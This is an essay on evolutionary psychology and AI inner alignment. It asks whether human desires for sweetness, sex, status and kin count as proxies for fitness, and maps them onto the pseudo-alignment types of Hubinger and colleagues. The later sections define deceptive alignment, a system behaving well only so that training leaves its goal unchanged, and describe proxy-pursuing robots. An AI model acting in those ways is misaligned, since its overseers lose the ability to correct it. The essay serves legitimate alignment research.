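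Natural selection doesn't have this problem, because it depends on what actually happened to millions of individuals over thousands of generations. It can favour a disposition to help siblings by roughly the right amount without anyone observing what that amount is.

Cosmides and Tooby give two further reasons why a purely general-purpose mind would fail. First, what counts as a mistake differs between areas of life. Sex with relatives is a mistake, but someone who learned from this to avoid relatives would make another mistake by failing to help them. Second, a mind with no built-in guidance would have to consider every possible course of action, and the number of possibilities grows exponentially with the complexity of the problem.

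The argument about mistakes is weaker than it looks, because a single standard, the effect on fitness, applies to sex, food and help alike. Nobody can observe that effect in time, so this argument depends on the one about evidence. Cosmides and Tooby also conclude more than the missing evidence requires when they hold that the mind contains many specialized mechanisms, each for a particular type of problem. A mostly general-purpose reasoner with a modest set of inborn likes and dislikes would also cope without that evidence, and it would have proxies too.

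### What a genome can specify

In their second argument, Hubinger and colleagues explain why it would be difficult for people to be born knowing what promotes fitness, rather than having to learn it. Training in deep learning directly adjusts the numbers inside the network, whereas selection acts on DNA, which determines the structure of the brain only indirectly. Hubinger and colleagues call this an information funnel and think it creates pressure towards brains with short descriptions.

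A desire for food can have a short description because food is closely connected to what people see, smell and taste. But nothing early humans perceived would have let them infer that DNA exists or how their actions affected its spread. To want genetic fitness, they would have needed an inborn model of DNA and of the many things that influence inclusive fitness, and their senses could not have helped to fill in the details. Many more goals match fitness only under ancestral conditions than match it everywhere, so some of the former are also likely to be simpler.

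Samuelson and Swinkels make a similar comparison with carrots. Some people like carrots slightly more than others do, and selection can favour whichever degree of liking leads to the most descendants, however complicated the reasons. Evolving an understanding of those reasons is much harder. The brain would need to represent vitamin A, its effects on the body, and how those effects change reproduction, and mutation and selection would have to find all of this by trial and error. People seem to have some inborn knowledge of grammar, but a basic grammar fits into a couple of dozen pages, while a summary of what is now known about nutrition would take thousands. Samuelson and Swinkels suspect that even this summary would guide people less well than their tastes do.

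The same goes for sex. Samuelson and Swinkels cite an estimate that a random sexual encounter has about a 2 per cent chance of leading to a successful birth. The chance varies with the partner's health, age and other visible features. Mutations can easily strengthen or weaken sexual desire, or attract people to symmetrical faces, but they can hardly produce someone who knows these probabilities.

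These arguments explain well why nobody is born wanting to raise the frequency of their alleles. They explain less well why people don't mainly want descendants, since people who have never heard of DNA still understand what a grandchild is.

### Why nature would give people utility functions

Economists have formally modeled the same idea as a principal–agent problem. In a firm, the owner (the principal) relies on a manager (the agent) who knows more about its daily business. The owner cannot make every decision, so she designs a contract that leads the manager to make good ones. In the evolutionary version, natural selection is the principal, the individual is the agent, and an inherited utility function serves as the contract. The principal here is a metaphor for the long-run result of trial and error. The individual knows where game is plentiful this week, while the inherited utility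 function reflects how food affected the survival of many generations of ancestors.

*Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior* (Robson and Robalino, 2025) illustrates this with a forager who must decide which foods to look for and where. The chance of finding each food in each place changes too quickly for selection to build in the right choice. But the effect of a given mixture of foods on reproduction stays the same for a long time. The forager therefore does best to inherit a preference for the right mixture and use local knowledge to get it. If the chances of finding food had also stayed the same, selection could have fixed the behaviour itself, and the forager would not have needed a utility function.

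The idea goes back to Robson (2001), *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, which considers a bandit problem, where someone repeatedly chooses among options with unknown odds, like a gambler facing several slot machines. Robson shows that if the utility of each outcome reflects the rate at which it produces expected offspring, a simple rule of thumb quickly adapts to any odds and gives the best evolutionary result, without requiring beliefs about probabilities. Conversely, anyone following a rule that gives the best result whatever the odds must act as if they had this utility function.

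Robson and Robalino argue that an individual can't rely on counting its offspring and repeating whatever produced more of them, because a lifetime contains too few offspring to learn from. In their example, option A produces two offspring with probability 2/3 and one with probability 1/3, while option B has these probabilities reversed. The individual tries each option once and then commits to the one that produced more, or tosses a coin if they tie. A wins with probability 4/9 and ties with probability 4/9, so the individual commits to A with probability 4/9 + 2/9 = 2/3. After committing, it averages 1.56 offspring, whereas an individual born preferring A averages 1.67.

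In Samuelson and Swinkels's model, the agent makes a single decision, whether to accept an option such as an opportunity to eat. It survives to reproduce with probability *p* if it accepts and *q* if it rejects. It observes an imperfect signal of each probability and turns both signals into estimates by the same rule. Success has a utility of 1, and accepting has a utility of *y*, which is the pleasure of eating for its own sake. Let Δ be the true difference *p* − *q*, and let *δ* be the agent's estimate of it. The agent accepts whenever *y* + *δ* is greater than zero, and the value of *y* that gives it the best chance of success satisfies

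E(Δ | *δ* = −*y*) = 0

When the agent is undecided between eating and not eating, the two options should actually be equally good on average. Pleasure in eating is therefore useless only if the agent's estimates are already right, on average, when it judges the options equal. If the agent understood the world perfectly, its best utility function would be its expected number of descendants, and any extra liking for food or sex would make it do worse.

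In one of their examples, pleasure compensates for a mistaken estimate. The chance of surviving with the food, *p*, is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and the agent observes it exactly. The chance of surviving without the food, *q*, is always 1/3, but the agent's signal of it is pure noise between 0 and 1. An agent that cares only about surviving eats when *p* is higher than this signal, and it survives 50 per cent of the time, no better than if it always ate. The best value of *y*, the strength of the taste for food, is 1/3. An agent with this taste sometimes eats when it believes eating is more dangerous than not eating, yet it survives 52.5 per cent of the time. An agent that knew *q* would survive 55.6 per cent of the time and would need no taste for food.

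The result depends on the agent applying one rule to all its signals, however reliable each is. Samuelson and Swinkels admit that this assumption is unrealistic if taken literally, but they use it to represent the more plausible idea that people's ways of forming beliefs are crude compared with the variety of situations they face.

In the model, the strength of a desire also need not match the importance of its object. It depends on the error people would make without the desire when they are close to undecided. Someone who enjoys sex and knows that courtship leads to it needs no separate taste for courtship. By contrast, people can hardly stop themselves from blinking or coughing, and they are unlikely to have good reasons of their own for trying.

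Samuelson and Swinkels explain temptation in the same way. A hunter can learn much about how dangerous hunting is this season, but several years of plenty are poor evidence that there will be no famine next year. He can therefore judge whether to go hunting more reliably than whether he can safely leave meat uneaten. If he had a strong general taste for steak, he would go on hunts that he rightly thinks are too dangerous, but if he had a weak one, he might pass up a steak in front of him. A desire that grows stronger when the steak is present avoids both mistakes. They use this to explain why cashews are harder to resist on the coffee table than in the pantry. If they are right, some conflict between what people want and what they judge best would have existed in the ancestral environment too.

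It would be easy to conclude from these models that selection builds proxies in place of a desire for offspring. But Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, find that the simplest utility function that works in their model contains both:

*U* = *y* + *α*(*x*, *s*)

Here *y* is the number of offspring, adjusted for quality, *x* is what the individual does, such as eating, and *s* is what the evolutionary past reveals about the environment, which the individual does not know. The term *α* adds a liking or dislike for the action itself, and it has more weight the more precise *s* is compared with the individual's own information. For example, partners with compatible immune systems appear to smell good to each other. People can't perceive the compatibility directly, but the smell makes them act as if they could.

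Someone with this utility function would knowingly give up some expected offspring for more food. This is still the best design for fitness, because the person underestimates how much food contributes to it. Sacrificing expected offspring for something else therefore does not prove that a desire is misaligned under ancestral conditions.

Rayo and Robson also note that other formulas would work. Since the number of offspring depends on actions and circumstances, one could write the utility function in terms of those and leave offspring out. In general, the function cannot be offspring alone. The model thus gives a reason for people to want food for its own sake, but does not determine how strongly they should want children. If the model is extended so that one person's preferences depend on what others choose, it produces an effect like keeping up with the Joneses. This is a small step towards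 explaining the desire for status, although matching other people's choices is not the same as wanting their esteem.

All these models derive the utility functions that selection would favour if it found the best ones available. They were built to explain known facts, such as the liking for food. They show that the explanation is coherent but do not test it against a rival explanation.

### A proxy against a noisy estimate

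An invented example shows how a small advantage in information can decide which desire spreads. In a species that reproduces by cloning, each individual must settle at one of two camps. Individuals average 1.2 surviving offspring at the better camp and 0.8 at the worse one, but which camp is better varies from one individual to the next. Half the population, the estimators, want as many surviving offspring as possible, so they estimate the difference between the camps and choose the one that seems better. The true difference is 0.4, but their estimates have a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.8, so they choose correctly 69 per cent of the time. The other half want only sweet fruit and settle where the fruit is sweeter, which is the better camp 90 per cent of the time.

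| Design | Chooses the better camp | Average surviving offspring |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates offspring with noise | 69% | 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.69 = 1.08 |
| Follows sweetness | 90% | 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.90 = 1.16 |

The fruit-lovers have about 8 per cent more offspring per generation. After ten generations they outnumber the estimators by two to one, and after fifty by about forty to one, although no fruit-lover cares about having offspring.

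The fruit-lovers' advantage depends on how well sweetness predicts the better camp. If its accuracy fell from 90 per cent to 50, the fruit-lovers would average 1.0 and the estimators would start to gain on them. An estimator born knowing that sweetness indicates the better camp nine times out of ten would do at least as well as a fruit-lover. The estimators therefore lose because they lack information that selection has given the fruit-lovers, not because of their goal.

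A proxy can also help an agent that learns by trial and error. Suppose a simulated animal's fitness depends only on how much of its life it spends not hungry, and it cannot eat while thirsty. If it is rewarded only for not being hungry, it has to learn by experience that drinking makes eating possible, and it may go hungry for much of its life before it does. An extra reward for drinking could shorten this period and make the animal fitter, even though drinking is not part of the fitness measure. An animal with unlimited time to learn would gain almost nothing from the extra reward, because the hungry period before it learned this would be a negligible part of its life.

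### Preferences that other people can read

Even a perfectly informed individual might have higher fitness if it wanted something other than fitness and others could tell what it wanted. In another invented case, a thief is considering whether to steal food from someone, who would lose 2 units of fitness. If the victim fought back afterwards, the victim would lose 1 more unit and the thief would lose 5. A victim who cares only about fitness will not fight back, since the food is already gone, so a thief who can tell this will steal and the victim will lose 2 units. A victim who hates being robbed will fight back even at a loss, so a thief who can tell this will leave the food alone and the victim will lose nothing.

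The advantage depends on whether thieves can recognize vengeful people. If thieves can't tell who is vengeful, and vengeful people are rare, they will steal from everyone. Vengeful people then lose 3 units and the others lose 2, so selection favours the desire for fitness.

*What to Maximize if You Must* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2003) argues that this sort of advantage exists in almost every game, because some distortion of a player's real payoffs leads opponents to respond in ways that benefit the player. Selection then does not lead a population to maximize its real payoffs. *Evolution of Preferences* (Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya, 2007) examines how much this depends on whether players can observe each other's preferences. When none of them can, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the game in which the payoffs are fitness, meaning that no player could gain fitness by acting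 differently while the others carried on as before. Hidden preferences can still depart from fitness under selection if individuals with similar preferences tend to interact with each other, as relatives often do.

This strategic explanation fits anger, pride and perhaps some of the concern for status, because these affect how other people behave and often show in the face and voice. It explains little about the taste for sugar. It also works only if the displays are hard to fake, since otherwise selection would favor people who looked vengeful but didn't fight.

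### Why people don't chiefly want grandchildren

Our ancestors' ignorance of DNA probably isn't the only reason they didn't evolve a desire for fitness, because they could still think about grandchildren. A desire for as many surviving grandchildren as possible requires no knowledge of genetics and would track fitness much more closely than a taste for sugar does. If people lacked a desire for fitness only because they lacked a suitable concept, selection should have given them this desire and made it stronger than the others. It doesn't appear to have done so. Many people like the thought of having a few grandchildren, but they may prefer two to a hundred, and on most days comfort, curiosity and status have more influence on what they do.

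This succeeds as an objection to the DNA argument. The lack of a concept cannot be the whole explanation, because a good enough concept was available.

The argument from computation holds up better. Someone who wanted only grandchildren would still have to work out how the stubbed toe, or a friendship formed this year, might affect how many they have in forty years. They also couldn't learn from results, because grandchildren arrive after most of the decisions that affect their number. But this is only a reason against wanting grandchildren and nothing else. People could want them intensely while also disliking pain and enjoying food, and Rayo and Robson's formula allows this combination.

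A better reply draws on Samuelson and Swinkels's point about undecided cases. A new desire spreads only if it improves some decisions. Suppose that ancestors who enjoyed sex and became attached to their babies already raised nearly as many children as their circumstances allowed. A strong desire for grandchildren would then have changed little of what they did, and selection for it would have been weak. A defender of the objection can answer that even then, people must often have chosen comfort or status over children, so the desire would have made a difference. Settling this would require evidence about how ancestral people made such choices, but the objection relies heavily on introspection by modern people, which is a poor substitute.

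The order in which desires evolved may matter too. Hunger and sexual desire are much older than any animal that could think about its grandchildren. Hubinger and colleagues argue that a process that improves a system in small steps tends to develop parts that are useful on their own before parts that depend on others. An animal benefits from seeking food even if it doesn't understand how food leads to descendants, but that understanding is of little use until it can find food. They therefore suggest that a system may first become good at pursuing proxies and only later, if at all, become robustly aligned. It may also be much harder for selection to attach a desire to the idea of a grandchild, which each brain must learn for itself, than to attach pleasure to a signal from the tongue.

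## What do these desires respond to, and how well did that track fitness?

A proxy must have worked in the past, as seeking red objects did in the training mazes. If a desire for sweet food or status never helped our ancestors leave descendants, it is a by-product of something else, and the comparison with training fails.

Checking how well a desire tracked fitness requires distinguishing the cue that the body or brain detects, the feeling that the cue produces, and the effect on descendants, which nobody feels.

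| Desire | Cue | Feeling | Proposed link to fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweet food | Sugar molecules on the tongue | Pleasure in the taste | Calories |
| Sex | A partner's looks, smell and behaviour | Sexual desire | Conception |
| Having a child | Perhaps other people's babies | Longing for a baby | Timing and number of births |
| Caring for a child already born | Contact with that child | Attachment | The child survives |
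| Status | Other people's deference and admiration | Pride | Mates, allies and food |
| Helping siblings and avoiding sex with them | Years of living together; seeing one's mother care for a newborn | Affection and sexual aversion | Help reaches relatives; less inbreeding |

### Sweetness

Two proteins, T1R2 and T1R3, join to form the main sweet-taste receptor in rodents and primates. The receptor detects certain molecules, not calories, which is why artificial sweeteners taste sweet. Ethylene glycol, used as antifreeze, is sweet but poisonous, and *The Human Sweet Tooth* reports that it causes a large share of accidental poisoning deaths in dogs.

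*Genetic and Environmental Influences on Sweet Taste Liking and Related Traits* reports that newborn humans, like most newborn mammals, respond to sweet tastes with positive facial expressions and sucking. It mentions the common view that this response draws them to breast milk. Beauchamp (2016), in *Why do we like sweet taste*, calls the liking for sweetness innate but adds that experience after birth can shape it.

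If selection maintains the sweet receptor because sugar marks useful food, an animal that eats only meat, such as a cat, should be able to lose it. Cats are indifferent to sugar, and *Pseudogenization of a Sweet-Receptor Gene Accounts for Cats' Indifference toward Sugar* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2005) traced this to a broken gene. The cat's T1R3 gene looks normal and is active in its taste buds, but its T1R2 gene is missing 247 letters of DNA. Cells read genes three letters at a time, and 247 is not a multiple of three, so the deletion garbles everything after it and soon produces a stop signal. Li and colleagues found no trace of the T1R2 protein in cat taste buds.

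Six other cats, a tiger and a cheetah all had the same deletion. The gene had also gained more stop signals, which suggests that selection no longer removed damage to it. Li and colleagues could not tell whether cats' ancestors lost the receptor before or after they stopped eating plants, so the broken gene may have helped cause the change in diet.

Several other lineages of meat-eaters have independently lost sweet taste, although *A Matter of Taste* notes that the Canadian otter and the ferret still have an intact gene. Birds lost the gene for T1R2 long ago. But hummingbirds, which live largely on sugary food, taste sugar with a receptor that originally detected amino acids, as *Functional Analyses of Bitter Taste Receptors in Domestic Cats (Felis catus)* recounts. This is the best evidence of the group, because it is hard to see why selection would rebuild a sugar detector from other parts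 unless detecting sugar was useful. The fit between taste and diet is still loose, since *The Bamboo-Eating Giant Panda (Ailuropoda melanoleuca) Has a Sweet Tooth* reports that giant pandas like sugar even though they eat almost nothing but bamboo.

In *Why Do Sugars Taste Good?*, Ramirez (1990) found the evolutionary origin of the preference for sugar puzzling, because sugars have relatively low nutritional value and animals have no specific tastes for other nutrients they need more. But sweetness only has to accompany good food and be easy to detect to be a useful cue. Ramirez points out that most plant foods contain moderate amounts of sugar, so sweetness could have guided animals to food that was worth eating for other reasons too.

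Fruit and honey were the concentrated sources of sugar for human ancestors. *Honey, Hadza, hunter-gatherers, and human evolution* (Marlowe, Berbesque and colleagues, 2014) reports that virtually all foragers in warm climates eat honey. Among the Hadza of Tanzania, both sexes rank it as their favourite food, and men climb tall baobab trees to raid hives of stinging bees. *Oral health in transition* estimates that Hadza living in the bush get about half their calories from wild plants, including baobab fruit, berries, figs and tubers.

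How much honey foragers eat is harder to establish. *Comparing measured dietary variation within and between tropical hunter-gatherer groups* (Lieberman, Worthington and colleagues, 2023) compiled 15 studies of 11 groups. Honey supplied 0 to 22 per cent of calories, and about 9 per cent or more in six of the groups. Two studies of the Hadza gave 5 and 18 per cent, and two of the Aché of Paraguay gave 3 and 22 per cent. Popular accounts can give much higher figures. Smithsonian Magazine's *Humans, the Honey Hunters* says honey can make up 80 per cent of the Efe's calories, while the study of the Efe in the compilation measured 15 per cent.

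Lieberman and colleagues also warn against judging a craving by its effect on health, because selection favours food preferences that increase reproduction even if they make people ill later in life. The liking for honey could therefore have increased fitness even among people whose teeth it ruined. The evidence shows that animals tend to keep the taste for sweetness when they eat plants and often lose it when they don't. It doesn't show directly that ancestors who liked sweetness more had more children, but it is about as close as anyone can get for a trait much older than our species.

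### Sex, wanting a child and loving one

People can want sex without wanting a baby, want a baby without much wanting sex, or love a baby they never wanted to have, although they often speak of a single urge to reproduce. In a 2012 study of "baby fever", Gary and Sandra Brase asked students and an online sample how often they felt a strong physical and emotional desire for a baby. Women reported it more often than men, and differences in general desire for sex did not account for this, so the longing doesn't seem to be just a side effect of the sex drive.

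Attachment to a particular child can arise without either desire. Virgin female rats usually avoid pups, but Jay Rosenblatt found in 1967 that after several days with pups, they began to retrieve and crouch over them, as did males. Human adoptive parents similarly become attached to a child without a pregnancy, although they usually wanted a child beforehand.

Studies of fathers give further evidence that seeking mates and caring for children can vary separately. *Men's status and reproductive success in 33 nonindustrial societies* (von Rueden and Jaeggi, 2016) cites studies in which men's testosterone tends to be lower after they become fathers. Among the Tsimane, who farm and forage in Amazonian Bolivia, men had fewer affairs as they acquired more dependents. Hadza men with newborns in camp brought in more of the foods that people share less widely.

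Before effective contraception, desire for sex was obviously connected to births. It is less obvious that wanting more sex, or more partners, led to more surviving children. Researchers studying industrialized populations often measure men's number of partners or taste for casual sex instead of their number of children. *A meta-analysis of the association between male dimorphism and fitness outcomes* notes that these researchers assume such measures correlated with reproductive success in ancestral men.

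Parental attachment has the most secure link to fitness, since a human infant dies without care, though parents have sometimes abandoned newborns when times were hard. The desire for a child has the least secure link. Like a wish for grandchildren, it may have made little difference to reproduction where sex reliably led to pregnancy. The Brases also consider the possibility that it evolved to regulate when people have children.

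### Status

Von Rueden and Jaeggi define status as relative access to contested resources within a group, particularly the deference or admiration of its members. People can gain it through dominance, by being able to harm others, or through prestige, by being able to benefit them. People have no sensory receptor for status, and no single cue indicates it.

To test whether higher-status men had greater reproductive success, von Rueden and Jaeggi combined 288 statistical results from 46 studies of men in 33 nonindustrial societies. They chose these societies to limit the effects of contraception and modern medicine. The studies measured status by physical formidability, hunting skill, wealth or political influence, and reproductive success by surviving children, births, child deaths, success in finding mates, or qualities of the wife such as her age and productivity. The researchers weighted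 each result by its precision and accounted for the shared ancestry of related cultures.

The overall correlation was 0.19, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.09 to 0.31. Many anthropologists had expected a weaker association among foragers, who tend to be more egalitarian, but the analysis found no significant difference:

| Way of life | Results | Association between status and reproduction |
|---|---|---|
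| Foraging | 64 | 0.18 |
| Garden cultivation | 108 | 0.17 |
| Agriculture | 101 | 0.18 |
| Herding | 15 | 0.29 |

The results depended little on how the original studies measured status and more on marriage customs. The association between status and number of surviving children, the measure closest to fitness, was 0.30 in societies that allowed men several wives and 0.19 in monogamous ones. Across the sample, status was more strongly associated with mating and births than with child survival.

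In other primates, the correlation between a male's rank and his mating success was about 0.66 (0.80 on the transformed scale originally used; converting the human figure hardly changes it). The primate figure covers only mating success, so the comparison with humans is rough, but the human association is clearly weaker.

A hypothetical example shows what a correlation of 0.19 could mean for selection. Suppose that men in some society average four surviving children, with a standard deviation of 2.5. A man one standard deviation above average in status would then have about 0.19 × 2.5 = 0.48 more children. To estimate the effect of wanting status, suppose also that the desire correlates 0.3 with having status and affects reproduction in no other way. A man one standard deviation above average in the desire would have about 0.3 × 0.48 = 0.14 more children, an advantage of under 4 per cent.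 That would be enough for the desire to spread over many generations if differences in it were partly inherited. The 0.19 comes from the meta-analysis, but the 0.3 is an assumption because the meta-analysis did not measure desire.

It also cannot show that status caused the extra children. Strong, healthy men might have had both more status and more children anyway, and a large family can supply allies. Several of its measures, such as height and wealth, are traits that tend to bring status rather than status itself. Two studies come closer to measuring the good opinion of others. *Polygyny without wealth* found that among the BaYaka, Central African foragers who accumulate little wealth, men who were more popular in gift-giving games were more likely to have more than one wife. *The Tsimane Health and Life History Project* reports that Tsimane men with prestige had more children within marriage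 and that fewer of those children died, while dominance was associated only with having more children. Prestigious men most likely gained their advantage by marrying women who had started having children younger.

There is much less evidence about women. Von Rueden and Jaeggi describe the sources of women's status as an open question, although women in nonindustrial societies often have important roles in community decisions. According to *The Tsimane Health and Life History Project*, Tsimane women compete for status less overtly than men, but the competition is equally important. In a 2020 study of a Tsimane community, Sarah Alami and colleagues adjusted for household income, schooling and the parents' size, and found that the children of politically influential women were taller and heavier for their age and less often ill. Healthier children suggest higher fitness, but the study covers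 only one community, and nobody has published an equivalent of the 33-society analysis for women.

### Recognizing kin

People can't directly observe relatedness, the *r* in Hamilton's rule, so if selection shaped how they treat their siblings, that treatment must have depended on cues they could observe. In *The architecture of human kin detection* (2007), Debra Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides proposed two such cues and worked out who could use each.

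A girl who sees her mother nursing a newborn has strong evidence that the baby is her sibling. The baby can't get the same evidence about her, because she was born first. It can rely only on how long they live together under their parents' care. The number of years together should therefore help predict how younger siblings feel about older ones, but add little to predictions of how older siblings feel if they saw the baby with their mother.

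The researchers asked several hundred people about their brothers and sisters. They measured altruism by asking about favours done and willingness to donate a kidney, and they asked how disgusting the participants would find sex with the sibling. As predicted, people who had not seen their mother with the sibling as a newborn were more altruistic and more averse to sex the longer they had lived with the sibling. Among those who had, altruism and aversion were both high regardless of how long they had lived together.

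Fondness for the people one lives with would not by itself explain the sexual aversion, or why the years of living together mattered so much less to older siblings. Conscious belief about who is related doesn't explain the results well either, since living together predicted the same feelings towards step-siblings and adopted siblings whom participants knew to be unrelated. The study relied on self-reports and didn't count anyone's children. Even so, it is the clearest measured case of a cue standing in for a term in inclusive fitness.

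Such a cue only needs to be right on average. Suppose that nine in ten of the children a girl grew up with were full siblings and the rest were unrelated to her. Their average relatedness to her would be 0.9 × ½ = 0.45. If helping them all left her with one fewer child of her own, a disposition to help would spread as long as they gained more than 1 ÷ 0.45, or about 2.2, children in total. Among the unrelated children of a kibbutz, the average would be zero, so no gain to them could make the disposition spread.

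The kibbutz evidence is more mixed than it is usually presented. Joseph Shepher examined thousands of marriages in the early 1970s and found almost none between people who had grown up in the same children's group. Critics pointed out that marriage records do not measure desire. Such marriages might also have been rare because the groups were small and of a single age, while men often marry younger women, and because many young people met their partners elsewhere. When Eran Shor and Dalit Simchai interviewed people raised in kibbutzim for a 2009 article, many remembered being attracted to their peers, so the claim that the children felt no sexual interest in one another is doubtful. In 2012, Debra Lieberman and Thalma Lobel tested the idea better by comparing peers who had lived together for different lengths of time. Longer co-residence predicted both more altruism and more sexual aversion,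 so living together in childhood seems to change people's feelings by degrees.

Some families in Taiwan used to adopt a baby girl and raise her as their son's future wife. The anthropologist Arthur Wolf found that these couples had fewer children and divorced more often than couples who first met as adults. Wolf thought that growing up together had dulled their desire for each other. Critics have suggested that the adopted girls' poor treatment contributed to these outcomes, but Wolf found that the girl's age at adoption made a difference, as we would expect if living together in early childhood dulls desire.

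### What nobody can know about the past

Researchers have to base every claim about ancestral fitness on living people and animals, because desires and honey leave no fossils. Lieberman and colleagues point out that the foragers in their sample all trade with outsiders, often live in marginal places, and represent a tiny fraction of the groups that once existed. Even a perfect study of the Hadza would not show how those other groups lived. Marlowe and colleagues think that the earliest hominins took less honey than modern foragers do, though more than other great apes. Von Rueden and Jaeggi suggest that living foragers may be more egalitarian than past ones because others have pushed them onto poor land. If so, status may once have increased fitness more than it does in their data.

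The relevant past also differs from one desire to another. The liking for sugar is far older than humans, so forager diets can only help explain why people kept it. To measure how selection acted on any of these desires, researchers would need to know how much ancestral people varied in it, how much of that variation was inherited, and how much the desire raised or lowered the number of children they had. Nobody can recover these numbers for the Pleistocene. The best available evidence is that a cue predicts something useful across many present-day societies or species, and that there is no particular reason to think it didn't in the past.

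### The charge of just-so stories

Given such gaps, one can invent an evolutionary story for almost any trait. Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin made this criticism famous in 1979. Critics often call these stories "just-so stories", after Rudyard Kipling's tales of how animals got their features.

The philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd (1999) makes this charge more specific in *Evolutionary Psychology: The Burdens of Proof*. She supports applying evolution to psychology but argues that Cosmides and Tooby neglect the standards of evidence that biologists require. Her main example is a puzzle in which people choose which cards to turn over to check a rule. They do badly when the rule is abstract, but much better when it is "If you are to drink alcohol, then you must be over eighteen". Cosmides attributed the difference to an evolved mechanism for catching people who take a benefit without meeting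 the condition for it. Psychologists had a rival explanation, that people learn general ways of reasoning about permission from ordinary experience.

Lloyd argues that the experiments don't decide between Cosmides's theory and its rival. Cosmides could account for the results the rival explained only by treating every requirement as a cost, but a rule that blood donors must be HIV-negative costs the donor nothing. In Lloyd's view, Cosmides then used evolutionary theory to rule out the rival, even though the theory itself needed support.

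Tooby and Cosmides (2005), in *Conceptual Foundations of Evolutionary Psychology*, reply that the biologist George Williams had made Gould and Lewontin's points in 1966. Williams also set strict standards for telling adaptations from by-products and noise, so researchers could investigate which of these a trait was. Tooby and Cosmides blame the impression of after-the-fact storytelling on researchers who tried to explain behaviour directly by its benefits. Researchers who propose a mechanism can predict which information it uses, and experiments can then show that the prediction is wrong.

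This reply is good where researchers have tested such predictions, but they have done so very unevenly. The kin study predicted a difference between older and younger siblings that few people would have thought to look for and that could easily have failed to appear. The sweet-taste hypothesis predicts, with some exceptions, which animals should lose their sweet receptors. For status, a rival explanation remains open. Children might learn to want other people's esteem because it gets them food, company and later sex, which they already want. High-status men would have more children in that case too, so the correlation of 0.19 doesn't favor an inherited desire for status over a learned one.

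## Which type of pseudo-alignment do these desires exemplify?

The correlation between status and number of children could exist because one causes the other or because something else causes both. Hubinger and colleagues classify pseudo-aligned systems largely by such causal relationships, so we can test their categories on each human desire in turn.

### The types and their causal graphs

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *The Inner Alignment Problem*, the part of their paper that sets out the categories, start from the fact that a base optimizer selects systems by what they do, not by what their goals are. They express this in two steps:

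chosen *θ* = argmax<sub>*θ*</sub> E(*O*<sub>base</sub>(*π*<sub>*θ*</sub>))

*π*<sub>*θ*</sub> = argmax<sub>*π*</sub> E(*O*<sub>mesa</sub>(*π* | *θ*))

Here *θ* is a design, *π*<sub>*θ*</sub> is the behaviour it produces, and argmax means the option with the highest value. In the first line, the base optimizer picks the design whose behaviour scores best on the base objective. In the second, the system adopts the behaviour that best serves its own goal, the mesa-objective. The mesa-objective does not appear in the first line, so the base optimizer can select a system with any goal that leads to the right behaviour in training.

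A system is side-effect aligned if achieving its own goal directly increases the base objective in training. The paper's example is a cleaning robot whose goal is to sweep dusty floors as many times as possible. Sweeping cleans the floor, so the robot scores well. If it later gets a chance to scatter the dust back onto the floor, it will, so that it can sweep again.

In instrumental alignment the causation is reversed. Suppose the robot's goal is to have as much dust as possible inside its vacuum cleaner, and the easiest way to get dust in training is to clean the floor. The robot then cleans the floor as a means to its goal. If it finds a better source of dirt, such as the soil in a potted plant, it will vacuum that up instead.

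Side-effect alignment and instrumental alignment are both special cases of proxy alignment, in which increasing some *X* directly or indirectly increases both the mesa-objective and the base objective. The system pursues *X* for the sake of its own goal, and this also increases the base objective. If *X* is the mesa-objective itself, the system is side-effect aligned, and if *X* is the base objective, it is instrumentally aligned. *X* must be something the system can affect, since the system has to pursue it. Good weather might raise both objectives, but that would not make the system's efforts useful.

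In approximate alignment, the mesa-objective is roughly the same function as the base objective, and the two differ only because the system has to represent the mesa-objective internally. For example, if a network cannot represent its training objective perfectly, even the best-aligned version of the network will have some error.

A suboptimality-aligned system has the wrong goal and behaves well only because its knowledge, reasoning or means are limited. A deceptively aligned system temporarily serves the base objective so that training will not change its goal. Hubinger and colleagues count this as a form of instrumental alignment.

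Hubinger told Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP (2021) that the list of types was not exhaustive. He thought proxy alignment covered half of the possible cases and the other types were mostly edge cases.

### Sex and sweetness

In the ancestral environment, sex led to conception and births, and some of the children survived to have children of their own. If people want sex, they want something that causes fitness, so the desire is side-effect aligned. The causal link only has to hold on average, so it doesn't matter that most sexual encounters don't lead to a birth.

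*The Inner Alignment Problem* describes a toy environment with the same structure. Pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else turns it on. The base objective depends only on the lamp. An agent whose goal is to press the button and an agent whose goal is lamplight behave identically, since both press the button as often as they can. If the button is sex, the lamp is a baby and the delay is nine months, selection could not easily distinguish people who wanted sex from people who wanted babies. The comparison holds only until birth, because a baby, unlike a lamp, needs years of care. Someone who wanted only sex would have no reason to provide that care, so selection could still favor a separate attachment to children.

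A sweet sensation, unlike sex, does nothing for fitness by itself, because someone who could have the sensation without eating would get no calories. Here *X* is eating ripe fruit, and the taste and the energy are separate effects of it, since the sugar that stimulates the tongue also supplies energy. This fits the general form of proxy alignment but neither of the special cases.

More than one thing can serve as *X* here. Swallowing sugar causes both the taste and the energy, and so does finding a fruit tree, at an earlier step. The most informative choice is the last cause that the taste and the benefit share, because anything that produces the taste without it also misses the benefit. If the benefit was the energy in the sugar, the last shared cause is swallowing sugar. But Ramirez suggested that sweetness may have guided animals to food that was worth eating for other reasons. In that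 case the last shared cause is eating the fruit, and even real sugar, eaten on its own, would produce the taste without most of the benefit.

The contrast between sex and sweetness also depends on how we describe what people want. If they want the pleasure of sex, then sex causes both the pleasure and conception, and the graph has the same shape as the one for sweetness. If they want to eat fruit, rather than just taste something sweet, then their desire is side-effect aligned. The act and the pleasure normally came together in the ancestral environment, so there was little selection pressure to produce a desire for one rather than the other. It therefore matters little whether we call such a desire side-effect aligned or use the general label. Instrumental alignment is easier to distinguish because the person pursues fitness itself as a means to something else.

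### Status

Status can be both a cause and an effect of having children. A causal graph of this kind has no loops, so it has to show status at different ages as separate variables. A man's status at twenty-five may bring him a wife and allies, which lead to children by thirty. His children and in-laws may then bring him status at fifty. The first path makes his desire for status side-effect aligned, and the second makes it instrumentally aligned, since it gives him a reason to raise a large family to gain status.

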